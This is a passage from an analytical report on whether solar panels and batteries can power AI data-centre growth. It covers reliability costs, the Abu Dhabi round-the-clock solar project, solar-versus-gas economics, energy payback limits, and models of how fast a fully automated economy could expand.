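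Their results for 252 Chinese solar projects show how the cost rises as reliability approaches 100%. The table gives the lowest cost they found at each level of reliability. The last column is the increase in the total bill divided by the extra energy supplied. For a load that needs 100 MWh, for example, going from 90% to 95% reliability raises the bill from $2,700 (90 × $30) to $3,230 (95 × $34), or $106 for each of the five extra megawatt-hours.

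| Reliability | Average cost per MWh | Cost of each extra MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $30 | – |
| 95% | $34 | $106 |
| 97% | $37 | about $180 |
| 99% | $46 | about $480 |

These are estimates from rounded figures, and the cheapest project may differ from one reliability level to the next. Power at 99% reliability costs only $46 on average, but the last two percentage points cost more than ten times as much per unit as the first ninety. They are also the points a buyer can most easily do without.

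The cost at a particular site depends mainly on its worst run of cloudy days. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) modelled solar and battery systems across the continental United States that meet the full load in 99% of hours. They compared a dry site in Colorado with a foggy one in northern California that gets about the same sunlight over a year. Power costs $210 per MWh at the Colorado site and $610 at the California site, because the darkest five days are much darker at the California site.

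Studies that use a single year of weather can miss such spells. Dardour and colleagues used 2019, and Newkirk and colleagues used a composite "typical" year. When Newkirk and colleagues redesigned their systems for each year from 2010 to 2023, they found that using the typical year had underestimated costs by about 4.5% on average. A company that wants its data centre to run through the worst week in a decade would have to spend more than that extra 4.5%.

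### The Abu Dhabi project

The largest test of round-the-clock solar is a plant under construction in Abu Dhabi, with 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries. Its developers, the state-owned renewable energy developer Masdar and the Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC), intend it to deliver a constant 1 GW. They announced the plan in January 2025 and began construction that October, according to ESS News' *Masdar, EWEC break ground on 1 GW baseload solar-plus-storage project* (2025).

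At a capacity factor of 25%, the panels would produce about 31 GWh a day, 30% more than the load uses. The batteries could run the full load for 19 hours. The design has fewer panels and more storage than Ember's system, so it suits a place with little cloud.

The project costs $6.1 billion. Thirteen banks are lending $5.1 billion and Masdar is putting in the other $1 billion, according to PV Tech's *Masdar hits financial close on 5.2GW/19GWh ‘round-the-clock’ solar-plus-storage project*. At the world average prices in the sizing example, the same equipment would cost $6.13 billion, so those prices are realistic for a very large project in a country with good access to Chinese suppliers.

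Masdar calls the price of the electricity "globally competitive". Dardour and colleagues estimate it at $70 per MWh, assuming a construction cost of $5.94 billion, a 5% discount rate and a 20-year life. Repaying the construction cost on those terms takes about $54 of the $70, which leaves $16 for running the plant. A private developer that needed a 10% return would have to charge about $80 per MWh to repay the construction cost alone.

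In May 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Sungrow (2026) announced a contract to supply about two-fifths of the project's batteries (7.5 GWh) and inverters for half of its panels. Masdar expects the project to be fully operating in 2027, about two years after groundbreaking. Developers now wait longer than that for a large gas turbine.

The plant will show how often its supply falls short, and how well batteries last when they empty almost completely every night in desert heat. It will not prove that a data centre can run on solar alone, because it will supply a grid with other power stations that can cover any shortfall.

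### Data centres that already use solar

Most data centres that claim to run on solar power get it through the grid. Google's planned data centre in Minnesota will draw on 200 MW of solar this way, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*. Because it relies on the grid for backup, it still has to wait for a grid connection.

Crusoe, which rents out AI computing, has worked with the battery recycler Redwood Materials and the solar company Erthos on an off-grid system. Fierce Network describes it as suitable for smaller data centres. A gigawatt system would be much larger, and lenders and customers will want evidence from a project of intermediate size. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025) favours off-grid AI data centres but lists the lack of a large working example as a disadvantage. It also notes that operators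 are used to firm power from a utility, and that some find a variable source almost unthinkable.

### Solar or gas?

Gas is cheaper than solar and batteries in the United States, but solar may be faster to build. S&P Global compared the two for a hypothetical 627 MW data centre in West Texas. The construction costs in the table are calculated from S&P Global's prices, and the building times and the land per megawatt of panels come from Newkirk and colleagues.

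| 627 MW data centre in West Texas | Gas plant | Solar and batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 627 MW | 2,705 MW of panels, 9 GWh of batteries |
| Construction | $1.4 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Total cost over 20 years | $2.9 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Cost per MWh | $61 | $130 |
| Building time | about 4 years | about 2 years |
| Land | much less | about 11,300 acres (46 km²) |

Neither system in this comparison is fully reliable. S&P Global sized the panels and batteries for average conditions, so they would run short of power during several cloudy days in a row. A single gas plant is out of service for about 9% of the year, mostly for planned maintenance, and would need a backup too.

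Other estimates for the United States vary widely. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that solar power with 95% reliability costs about $110 per MWh in Texas, compared with $50 in Inner Mongolia. It attributes about three-quarters of such gaps to the batteries and extra panels, which are cheaper and easier to finance in China. Newkirk and colleagues estimate $270 per MWh for a 131 MW data centre in West Texas.

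Newkirk and colleagues' higher reliability explains only part of the difference. In the Chinese projects, going from 95% to 99% reliability raised the average cost by about a third. The same increase would bring McKinsey's figure to roughly $150. The rest of the difference probably comes from Newkirk and colleagues' other assumptions. They use American cost data in 2022 dollars and a 7% discount rate, and they size the system for the data centre's peak load. They also replace all the batteries in year 13, although those batteries would still have 89% of their original capacity.

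Even $270 assumes that the whole system runs on direct current, which is unusual. Vernon points out in *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable* that solar panels, batteries and computer chips all use direct current, while the grid and most data centres use alternating current. Newkirk and colleagues find that keeping everything on direct current saves 18% on average, because the owner buys no inverters and wastes less energy. With ordinary equipment, their West Texas system costs $330 per MWh. Some of the safety equipment for a direct-current system of this size is not yet on the market.

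Newkirk and colleagues nevertheless conclude that solar with direct current is the best choice in 85% of American locations, because it is faster to build. They count the computing a company loses while it waits for power. An Nvidia H100 rents for $2.40 an hour and draws about 0.9 kW with its share of the server, so each missing megawatt-hour means about $2,600 in lost rent. The difference between gas at $61 and solar at $270 is small by comparison. If gas plants took three years instead of four, solar would still be the best choice in about 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

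This method probably overstates the cost of waiting. A company loses the full rent only if its chips sit idle, and most companies would use them elsewhere or buy them later. A grid connection becomes the better choice in half of the locations if the loss is below $1.61 an hour, which is two-thirds of the rental price. Newkirk and colleagues also leave out the piston engines that many developers now buy instead of turbines.

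Their main point still holds under a more cautious calculation. On S&P Global's figures, solar and batteries cost about $5.3 billion more per gigawatt than gas over 20 years. At Patel's rental price of $10 billion a year, opening the data centre a little over six months earlier would cover the difference.

Acquiring land could take up some of the time saved. At 4.17 acres per megawatt, 6 GW of panels cover 25,000 acres, a square ten kilometres on each side. The land adds little to the total cost, but Newkirk and colleagues assume that a developer can acquire it without delay. Dourado's complaint about permits and local opposition applies to a site of that size at least as much as to a gas plant.

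### Adding gas generators

A data centre can keep most of the benefit of solar and avoid most of the expense by burning some gas. In a study published in December 2024, researchers from the payments company Stripe and two energy firms, Paces and Scale Microgrids, examined off-grid systems that combine solar panels, batteries and gas generators. They found that getting 44% of the energy from solar made economic sense for training AI models, and that up to 90% could suit companies willing to pay for lower emissions, according to pv magazine USA's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024).

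They also searched for suitable land in the American Southwest and found room for 1,200 GW of these systems. Even if that figure counts panels instead of data-centre load, it would be enough for about 200 GW of data centres, at 6 GW of panels per GW of data centres. That is more than the whole world has today. In *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch* (Baranko, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), the same researchers urge AI companies to invest in such projects. Some of them have a commercial interest in the answer. Campbell, for example, runs project development at Scale Microgrids.

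These designs use so much gas because, once an owner has bought generators to cover the worst week of the year, running them more often costs less than raising solar from 90% to 95%, even at Chinese prices. At a gas price of $7.70 per million British thermal units, which Newkirk and colleagues use for eastern Colorado, the fuel for a simple turbine costs about $90 per MWh.

Using generators only as a backup also makes it easier to stay below the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year that usually trigger the strictest federal review. If solar supplied 90% of the energy for a gigawatt load, the generators would emit about 97 tons. The cheaper design, with 44% solar, would emit about 540 tons and still face the review. The developer would also need a fuel supply and a permit that limits how long the generators run.

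### Letting the data centre slow down

A data centre can also reduce its load when the batteries run low. Suppose clouds halve the output of the 6 GW of panels for five days, from 36 GWh a day to 18. The data centre then falls 6 GWh short each day, or 30 GWh in all. Extra batteries to cover that shortfall would cost $4.2 billion, or about $400 million a year at 5% interest.

If the data centre instead ran at 75% of its normal power for those five days, it would need no extra batteries but would lose 30 GWh worth of computing. A data centre that just breaks even earns about $850 per MWh, so the loss would be about $26 million. Even at the H100 rental price, it would be less than $80 million. The extra batteries would pay for themselves only if such a spell came about sixteen times a year at the break-even price, or at least five times a year at the rental price.

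Newkirk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about how much reliability is worth buying. Raising reliability from 90% to 99% is worth about $200 per MWh in computing the owner would otherwise lose, which justifies the cost in every American climate zone they tested except Seattle's. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% is worth about a tenth as much, which doesn't justify the cost in any of those zones.

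A company can pause or slow the training of a model, but a person who asks a chatbot a question expects an answer within seconds. The operator can move such urgent work to a data centre with better weather only if that data centre has spare chips. Batteries at least give the operator several hours' warning before the power runs out, which is enough time to finish urgent work and stop the rest in an orderly way.

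### Data centres in orbit

Google and SpaceX are among the companies that have proposed putting data centres in space, where a satellite in the right orbit stays in sunlight almost all year. Sunlight there is also about a third stronger than the level used to rate panels on the ground, so 0.75 GW of panels could generate as much energy as several gigawatts of panels in a desert, and would hardly need batteries.

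Putting data centres in orbit could save at most the cost of the power system on the ground, which is $6.4 billion per gigawatt. Suppose the panels, computers and radiators together weighed 20 kg per kilowatt, which is probably optimistic. A gigawatt would then weigh 20,000 tonnes, and launching it could cost at most $320 per kg to break even. Launches now cost well over $1,000 per kg. The calculation also leaves out the higher price of equipment built for space and the difficulty of repairing it. Orbital data centres would make more sense if permits and land on Earth became so hard to get that no desert site could open in time.

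## How fast can solar and battery output itself expand?

Existing solar factories could make enough panels for the 30% scenario into the early 2030s, even if they never expanded. In the 100% scenario, data centres would need more panels by 2028 than the industry is on course to make. Making panels also takes energy, which physically limits how fast output can grow. If solar had to supply all of that energy itself, today's technology would allow growth of 30% a year but probably not 100%.

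### Today's factories

The Las Vegas system described earlier has 6 GW of panels and 17 GWh of batteries for each gigawatt of constant load. The table applies these ratios to the load data centres would add in a given year if solar supplied all their growth and watts per unit of chip output did not change.

| Scenario and year | Load added | Panels needed | Batteries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 2026 | 17 GW | 100 GW | 280 GWh |
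| 30%, 2030 | 47 GW | 280 GW | 810 GWh |
| 30%, 2035 | 176 GW | 1,060 GW | 3,000 GWh |
| 100%, 2026 | 55 GW | 330 GW | 940 GWh |
| 100%, 2028 | 221 GW | 1,330 GW | 3,800 GWh |
| 100%, 2030 | 886 GW | 5,300 GW | 15,100 GWh |

The world installed 511 GW of solar in 2025. In the 30% scenario, data centres would first need that much in a single year in 2033. They would need 810 GWh of batteries in 2030, 50% more than the storage BloombergNEF expects developers to install in 2026. Battery factories could already make 3,100 GWh a year in 2024, so the capacity exists. But the 2026 shortage of storage cells shows that idle production lines do not always make the kind of battery buyers want.

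If the world's solar capacity keeps growing by 27% a year, as it did in 2025, developers will install about 1,040 GW in 2028. In the 100% scenario, data centres alone would need 1,330 GW that year, and more batteries than all the world's factories could make in 2024. By 2030 they would need ten times as many panels as the world installed in 2025. If the power needed per unit of chip output fell by 10% a year, the 2030 figure would drop to 2,800 GW, still far above the trend.

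Solar has a better growth record than chips. The world's total solar capacity grew by about 31% a year from 2010 to 2025, which matches the pace of the 30% scenario. But it has not recently come close to doubling every year for several years in a row.

### The payback limit

Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules of energy to make and produces 10 megajoules a day. Its energy payback time is ten days. If its owner spends all of its output on making more panels, there will be a second panel after ten days, and the two will then make new panels twice as fast. In general, if *T* is the payback time in years and *f* is the share of solar output that goes into making new solar equipment:

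growth rate = *f* ÷ *T*

Since *f* cannot exceed 1, growth powered by solar alone cannot exceed 1 ÷ *T*. This is a continuous rate, which assumes that new panels start contributing immediately. A continuous rate *r* raises output by e^*r* − 1 over a year, so growth of 30% a year corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.26, and growth of 100% corresponds to 0.69.

Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays on how fast an automated economy could grow, puts the payback time at 1.57 years for an economy that runs on today's solar plants. This limits growth to a continuous rate of 0.64 per year (1 / 1.57), or about 90% a year. Growth of 30% a year, a continuous rate of 0.26, would use 41% of all solar output (0.26 × 1.57). Growth of 100% a year is impossible because it would use 109% of that output.

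The second result is less certain than the first. Studies that add up the energy used to make each component of a solar plant usually find an energy payback time of around a year. Carl Shulman, whose 2020 extrapolation of solar costs was discussed earlier, cited estimates of under a year for efficient panels in sunny places. If payback takes exactly a year, doubling solar output every year would use 69% of its electricity, leaving 31% for everything else, including the chips.

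### An economy that builds itself

Binder has a doctorate in physics and works on biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation. He starts with the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For example, steel mills need ore, coal and electricity, and mines need steel. He adds data on how much equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. He then assumes that robots and computers do all the work, and asks how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything.

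With only one industry the calculation is simple. If $100 of machines produces $60 of machines a year, and $20 of that goes on materials and wear, the economy can add $40 of machines to every $100, a growth rate of 0.4. For 398 industries, the same calculation becomes a matrix equation:

(*I* − *A* − *D*) *v* = *r* *K* *v*

For each dollar of an industry's output, *A* is the inputs it uses up, *D* is the equipment that wears out, and *K* is the equipment it holds. *I* is the identity matrix, and *v* is the mix of industries. The mix that solves the equation gives the maximum growth rate *r*, which economists call the Von Neumann growth rate. That mix has far more machinery, metal and construction than today's economy and far fewer consumer goods.

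The same data give a payback time for each industry, counting the inputs it needs indirectly through its suppliers. The last column of the next table is for an economy that has replaced its fuels with solar electricity.

| Industry | Payback with today's fuels | Payback with solar |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
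| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

If electricity comes from solar, the electricity industry is by far the slowest to expand. A solar plant needs a large area of equipment to collect energy, while a gas plant can be much smaller for the same output because the energy is already in its fuel.

Across the whole economy, the maximum rate is 1.15 with today's fuels and 0.48 with solar. The solar figure is below 0.64 because the economy also has to build its other industries. Those industries also limit the rate with today's fuels. If energy were free, that rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, and machine tools and steel would then be the slowest industries.

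Binder's headline numbers are easy to confuse, because different parts of the series describe different economies:

| Part of the series | Economy | Maximum rate | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Free labour, plants used as they are now | 0.61 | 84% |
| First | Robots at a price, plants run as in a national emergency, poorer ores, building delays | 0.59 | 80% |
| Second | Robots at a price, emergency running, 71 industries instead of 398 | 0.71 | 103% |
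| Fourth | Emergency running, no equipment that only serves human workers, today's fuels | 1.15 | 216% |
| Fourth | The same, but fully electric and solar-powered | 0.48 | 62% |

Fuels and solar can be validly compared only within the fourth part. Setting its solar figure beside the first part's 0.59 would greatly understate the penalty Binder finds for switching to solar. In the first part, Binder also finds that the free-labour rate rises from 0.61 to 0.77 if plants leave no machine idle during their existing shifts.

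The rates in the table don't account for consumption. In the first part, Binder estimates that a plausible saving rate would lower the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.32. The same saving rule would lower the solar economy's rate from 0.48 to about 0.25, or 29% a year, which is almost exactly the pace of McCluskey's slower scenario.

### Why the limit does not bind yet

The payback limit applies only if solar has to power its own expansion. Data centres use 1.7% of the world's electricity, so the rest of the energy system can supply the panel factories. Panel factories already run on whatever their local grid supplies.

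Making the panels for a gigawatt of data centres takes roughly 21 TWh, since 6 GW of panels at a 25% capacity factor produce about 13 TWh a year and have an energy payback time of 1.57 years. In the 30% scenario, making the panels for 2026 would take about 340 TWh, or 1.2% of the world's electricity. Making those for 2030 would take about 980 TWh, or 3% of the electricity the IEA expects the world to use that year.

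In the 100% scenario, making the panels would take 1,100 TWh in 2026 and 18,000 TWh in 2030. By then the panel factories would need more electricity than the chips, and together they would need as much as the IEA expects the whole world to use. In practice, the factories would get much of their energy as heat from coal or gas, which the world has more of, but making batteries would add to the total. This energy limit therefore starts to matter around 2030 in the 100% scenario and well after 2035 in the 30% scenario.

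For now, money is a bigger obstacle than energy. Shulman noted that a solar plant takes several times longer to earn back the money spent on it than to generate the energy used to build it, because most of the money goes on labour and equipment. He concluded that solar could easily power its own growth if there were enough demand.

Delays reduce the limit, because energy that has gone into a panel earns nothing until the panel is working. If *d* is the average delay in years between spending the energy and getting the first power, the maximum rate *r* satisfies:

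*r* × *T* × e^(*rd*) = 1

With a payback time of 1.57 years, a one-year delay between making equipment and using it cuts maximum growth from 90% to 52% a year. A two-year delay cuts it to 39%, and a four-year delay to 27%. The permits and lawsuits Dourado discusses would affect this limit only if they held up equipment that had already been made, such as panels in a field waiting for a grid connection. A developer who waits for a permit before ordering equipment loses time but doesn't tie up the energy needed to make it.

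### Getting there from today's economy

Even a fully automated economy could not grow at its maximum rate straight away, because it would begin with too many shops and too few foundries. In the second part of the series, Binder works out the fastest route from today's mix of American industries to the mix that grows fastest. Along this route, no industry can produce more than its equipment allows, and people must be able to consume at least as much as they do now.

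He first gives a simple version. Suppose investors put a fraction *i* of GDP each year into factories that run without people and reinvest everything they make. If *r* is the factories' growth rate and *k* is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output, their output matches the original economy's after:

time = ln(1 + *rk* ÷ *i*) ÷ *r*

Because of the logarithm, the time the economy takes to double depends only weakly on the amount invested. It doubles in about five years if investment is 13% of GDP, roughly what the United States now spends on buildings and equipment, and in about twelve years if investment is 0.1%.

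The full model covers 71 industries, and Binder uses the output of utilities as the best single indicator of the economy's size. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Utilities are the slowest of the important industries, and their output takes 2.4 years to double even if plants run around the clock, all possible output is reinvested and there are no building delays.

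More realistic assumptions bring this to four or five years. If the economy saves half its output and new equipment takes six months to start working, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. If it saves 30% and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Six months is fast for a large plant, but Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days.

Doubling in four to five years means growing 15–19% a year, while the IEA forecasts 3.6% growth for world electricity in 2026. Chip output grows even faster in both of McCluskey's scenarios, so computing would take a rising share of the electricity. If the world doubled its electricity output between 2025 and 2030, it would gain 28,600 TWh, nearly twice what data centres would need by 2030 in the 100% scenario. By the end of 2031, data centres would need more than the entire gain.

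The model cannot support a forecast for 2030, however, because its timeline starts only when machines can do all the work. The economy it describes is very different from today's, with about 20 million robots at work by the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth, at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

### A panel that pays back in days

Today's panels are slow to recoup what went into making them, partly because manufacturers build them to survive about 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, long life has little value, because a panel's first months of output matter far more than its last years. The fourth part of Binder's series therefore describes a solar power system designed to last one year and use as little material as possible.

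The panel is a plastic film that machines roll out over the ground and staple down, much like the sheeting farmers spread over crops. Two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light very well, are each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The film weighs about 100 grams per square metre and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. In a sunny place it produces an average of 40 watts per square metre:

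200 W of sunlight × 25% efficiency × 80% after dirt, heat and other losses = 40 W

4,100,000 joules ÷ 40 watts = about 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours

The rest of the system adds more to the payback time than the panels do. If the power has to travel 1,000 km and some of it has to be stored for the night, the payback time is 10.4 days. The cables, converters and pylons account for 6.6 days, the batteries for 2.0 and the panels for 1.8. For a data centre beside the panels, the total falls to 4.3 days.

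At such speeds, the factories matter as much as the panels. A furnace that lasts for decades normally adds almost nothing to the energy cost of each tonne of metal. In an economy that grows at a rate *r*, however, the average machine has existed for only 1 ÷ *r*, so its energy cost falls on far less output. Binder's example is a cell for smelting aluminium. It takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and about 62 terajoules' worth of aluminium passes through it in a year, so the cell has to run for 16 days before its output matches the energy that went into building it. Adding up 36 such processes gives:

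1 ÷ *r* = *T* + *rC*

Here *T* is the payback time of 10.4 days, and *C* measures the energy in the factories, which he puts at 154 days squared. Solving the equation gives a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, so the system doubles every 13 days. The doubling time rises to 16 days when he includes the time it takes to build the factories and process the materials. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's do, the system would double in about 32 days, not counting those delays.

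Nobody has built such a system, and Binder assumes abundant robot labour and decades of engineering progress. Companies do not yet make the perovskite panels at scale. The iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into metal and back, depend on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, far short of the 8,760 hours in a year of service. Binder designed the components and sized the factories with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and warns readers not to take the precise numbers too seriously. The design does show that the 1.57-year payback comes from today's panels rather than a physical limit, but it cannot help a data centre that needs power in 2028.

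Shulman reached a similar view by extending past trends. He expected payback times to fall to a few months once solar supplied a large share of the world's current energy, and to weeks or even days at the most extreme scales. As a check, he noted that some algae can reproduce in eight hours using only sunlight and material from the water. Binder thinks the comparison is limited because algae do not generate electricity or send it across a continent.

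### Materials and land

Minerals would not limit the film design at the scale McCluskey's scenarios need this decade. In the 100% scenario, data centres draw an average of about 1.8 terawatts (TW) in 2030. Binder calculates that a system ten times that size would need 16 million tonnes of copper, less than the world mines in a year. A system of about 100 TW would use up the known reserves of iodine and caesium, but iodine is also available from seawater at a higher price, and a different perovskite recipe could avoid caesium. Tin would run short at around 1,000 TW. Today's panels are much heavier, so they would reach mineral limits sooner.

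An economy that multiplies its factories needs metal for much more than panels, and miners use the best ores first. Mined copper ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that in an economy five times as large, mining a tonne of copper would take twice as much equipment. This slows growth only slightly, because iron and aluminium are far more plentiful and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. One reader of the series raised gold and silver as a harder case, calculating that extracting today's output of both from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces.

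Oil is the resource most likely to run out. Binder estimates that the world has already burned about half of the oil it can recover, and that the rest could support building roughly one more copy of today's buildings and machines. A reader replied that industry can make oil from coal or gas, which are more abundant. But burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate, so the rate of 1.15 with today's fuels could not last for many doublings. The lower solar rate therefore matters in the long run, even though it is not a constraint now.

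Land is plentiful. Newkirk and colleagues assume that solar panels need 4.17 acres per megawatt. At that density, the panels that data centres would add by 2030 would cover about 15,000 square kilometres in the 30% scenario (half the area of Belgium) and about 174,000 square kilometres in the 100% scenario (roughly the area of Uruguay). If the 100% scenario continued to 2035, the panels would cover about 4% of the world's land.

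Shulman calculated that covering the whole Earth with the best laboratory cells, including on floating platforms over the oceans, could supply about a thousand times as much energy as people now use. Reaching that upper limit would take ten doublings, or about 26 years of growth at 30% a year. Long before then, the panels would compete with farms, forests and homes, and dark panels on snow and ice would warm the planet. Shulman therefore treated the figure as a measure of the room for growth.

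### Objections to the fast estimates

Readers complained that the first part of Binder's series paired solar plants with only four hours of battery storage. He agreed that this was too little and that batteries can be expensive. The data-centre system described above has 17 hours. The first part found that adding batteries slows growth substantially, so an economy that needed solar power around the clock would grow more slowly than one that could use it whenever the sun shone.

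A second complaint bears more directly on McCluskey's argument. One reader thought that advanced chip factories, not energy, would be the main obstacle to doubling the economy's equipment every year, because they are so complex and slow to build. Binder, replying under the username djbinder, wrote that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that an economy can compensate for long lead times by starting more factories at once. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and might have missed a bottleneck within a larger industry.

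This reply works better for Binder's question than for McCluskey's. Binder asks how fast an economy could grow once its industries were in the right proportions. McCluskey's scenarios start from the chip industry as it is, with one company making all the EUV machines. An input-output table records that company's machines as dollars of equipment, as if any machine-builder could supply more of them. In the fourth part, Binder says that chips and robots might hold growth back more than energy does, because their supply chains are much longer.

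His answer also assumes that a computer able to replace a worker needs about as much computing power as a human brain. If it needed a thousand times as much, he wrote, the cost could slow growth considerably, though he expects any such slowdown to be temporary.

Davidson and Rose Hadshar make a similar estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robot factories would then take over, with their numbers doubling in about a year at first. Very small machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

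Davidson and Hadshar estimate the one-year doubling in two ways. First, American manufacturers produce value each year equal to about half of their physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and running factories day and night under better management would shorten that. Second, a $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would repay its cost in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because the robots would also have to build their own factories, then shorten it to a year or less because AI would replace the people who design and manage production. They expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

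They call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions. Its agreement with Binder's figures is weaker support than it seems, because Binder helped suggest the first method to them and Davidson commented on Binder's series.

Neither estimate gives the probability that any of this will happen. Vasco Grilo raised this point when he reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought Binder's analyses showed that rapid growth is possible but showed "very little about its likelihood". Binder partly concedes this in the first part, writing that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right.

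He does argue that growth would be fast if full automation happened. According to Forethought, the interview covers why competition makes it hard for anyone to choose slow growth. In the series he gives the example of two equal countries whose economies can grow at a rate of 0.8. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years. Governments that fear falling behind might speed up permits for solar plants, but they might equally agree with their rivals on limits, as some AI companies have recently proposed for AI.

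### When solar power can drive growth

These fast estimates all assume that machines do almost everything. In *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, a University of Arizona working paper, Lemoine (2025) asks what solar power could do for growth if most of the economy still needed people. He adds energy to a standard growth model and assumes no other technical progress, so any lasting growth in output per person must come from the energy source.

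In his model, wood and crops hold growth back because land is limited. Coal lets output keep up with population but cannot raise output per person. Oil can at most match coal, and only if wells yield enough energy. Solar panels are the only source that can drive growth, because factories can use energy from old panels to make new ones without finding new deposits.

This happens only under one of two conditions. In the first, energy can easily replace labour and capital in making panels, which means an elasticity of substitution above one. The panels must also return enough energy. Energy per person then grows at:

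growth rate = yearly energy return − wear − impatience

The yearly return is the energy a panel produces each year per unit of energy used to make it, or 1 ÷ *T*. Wear is the fraction of panels that fail each year, and impatience is the rate at which people discount the future. Evidence for the first condition is weak. The closest estimate Lemoine cites is an elasticity of about 0.42 for mining. If the elasticity is also below one for solar panels, and their energy return is low, output per person shrinks.

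The second condition is that robots make the panels, and robots and energy make the robots. The elasticity can then equal one if panels and robots are productive enough. Lemoine notes that many companies are already automating panel factories and installation, though nobody has robots that can build themselves.

Even when the first condition holds, growth is slow. In Lemoine's simulation output per person rises by 0.2–0.3% a year, about a hundredth of the rates in Binder's work. One reason is that energy itself grows slowly in that simulation, by at most about 4% a year in the long run. The other is that people still have to help make the final goods, so extra energy does less and less by itself. Output per person grows at only a fraction of the rate of energy per person:

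fraction = energy's share of income ÷ (energy's share + labour's share)

If energy earns 5% of income and labour 60%, the fraction is one-thirteenth. Solar power growing by 30% a year would then raise output per person by only about 2% a year. Binder gets much faster growth because machines replace labour in his model, which removes labour's share from the formula. Solar panels would speed up the whole economy only if the chips they power did most of the work people do now.
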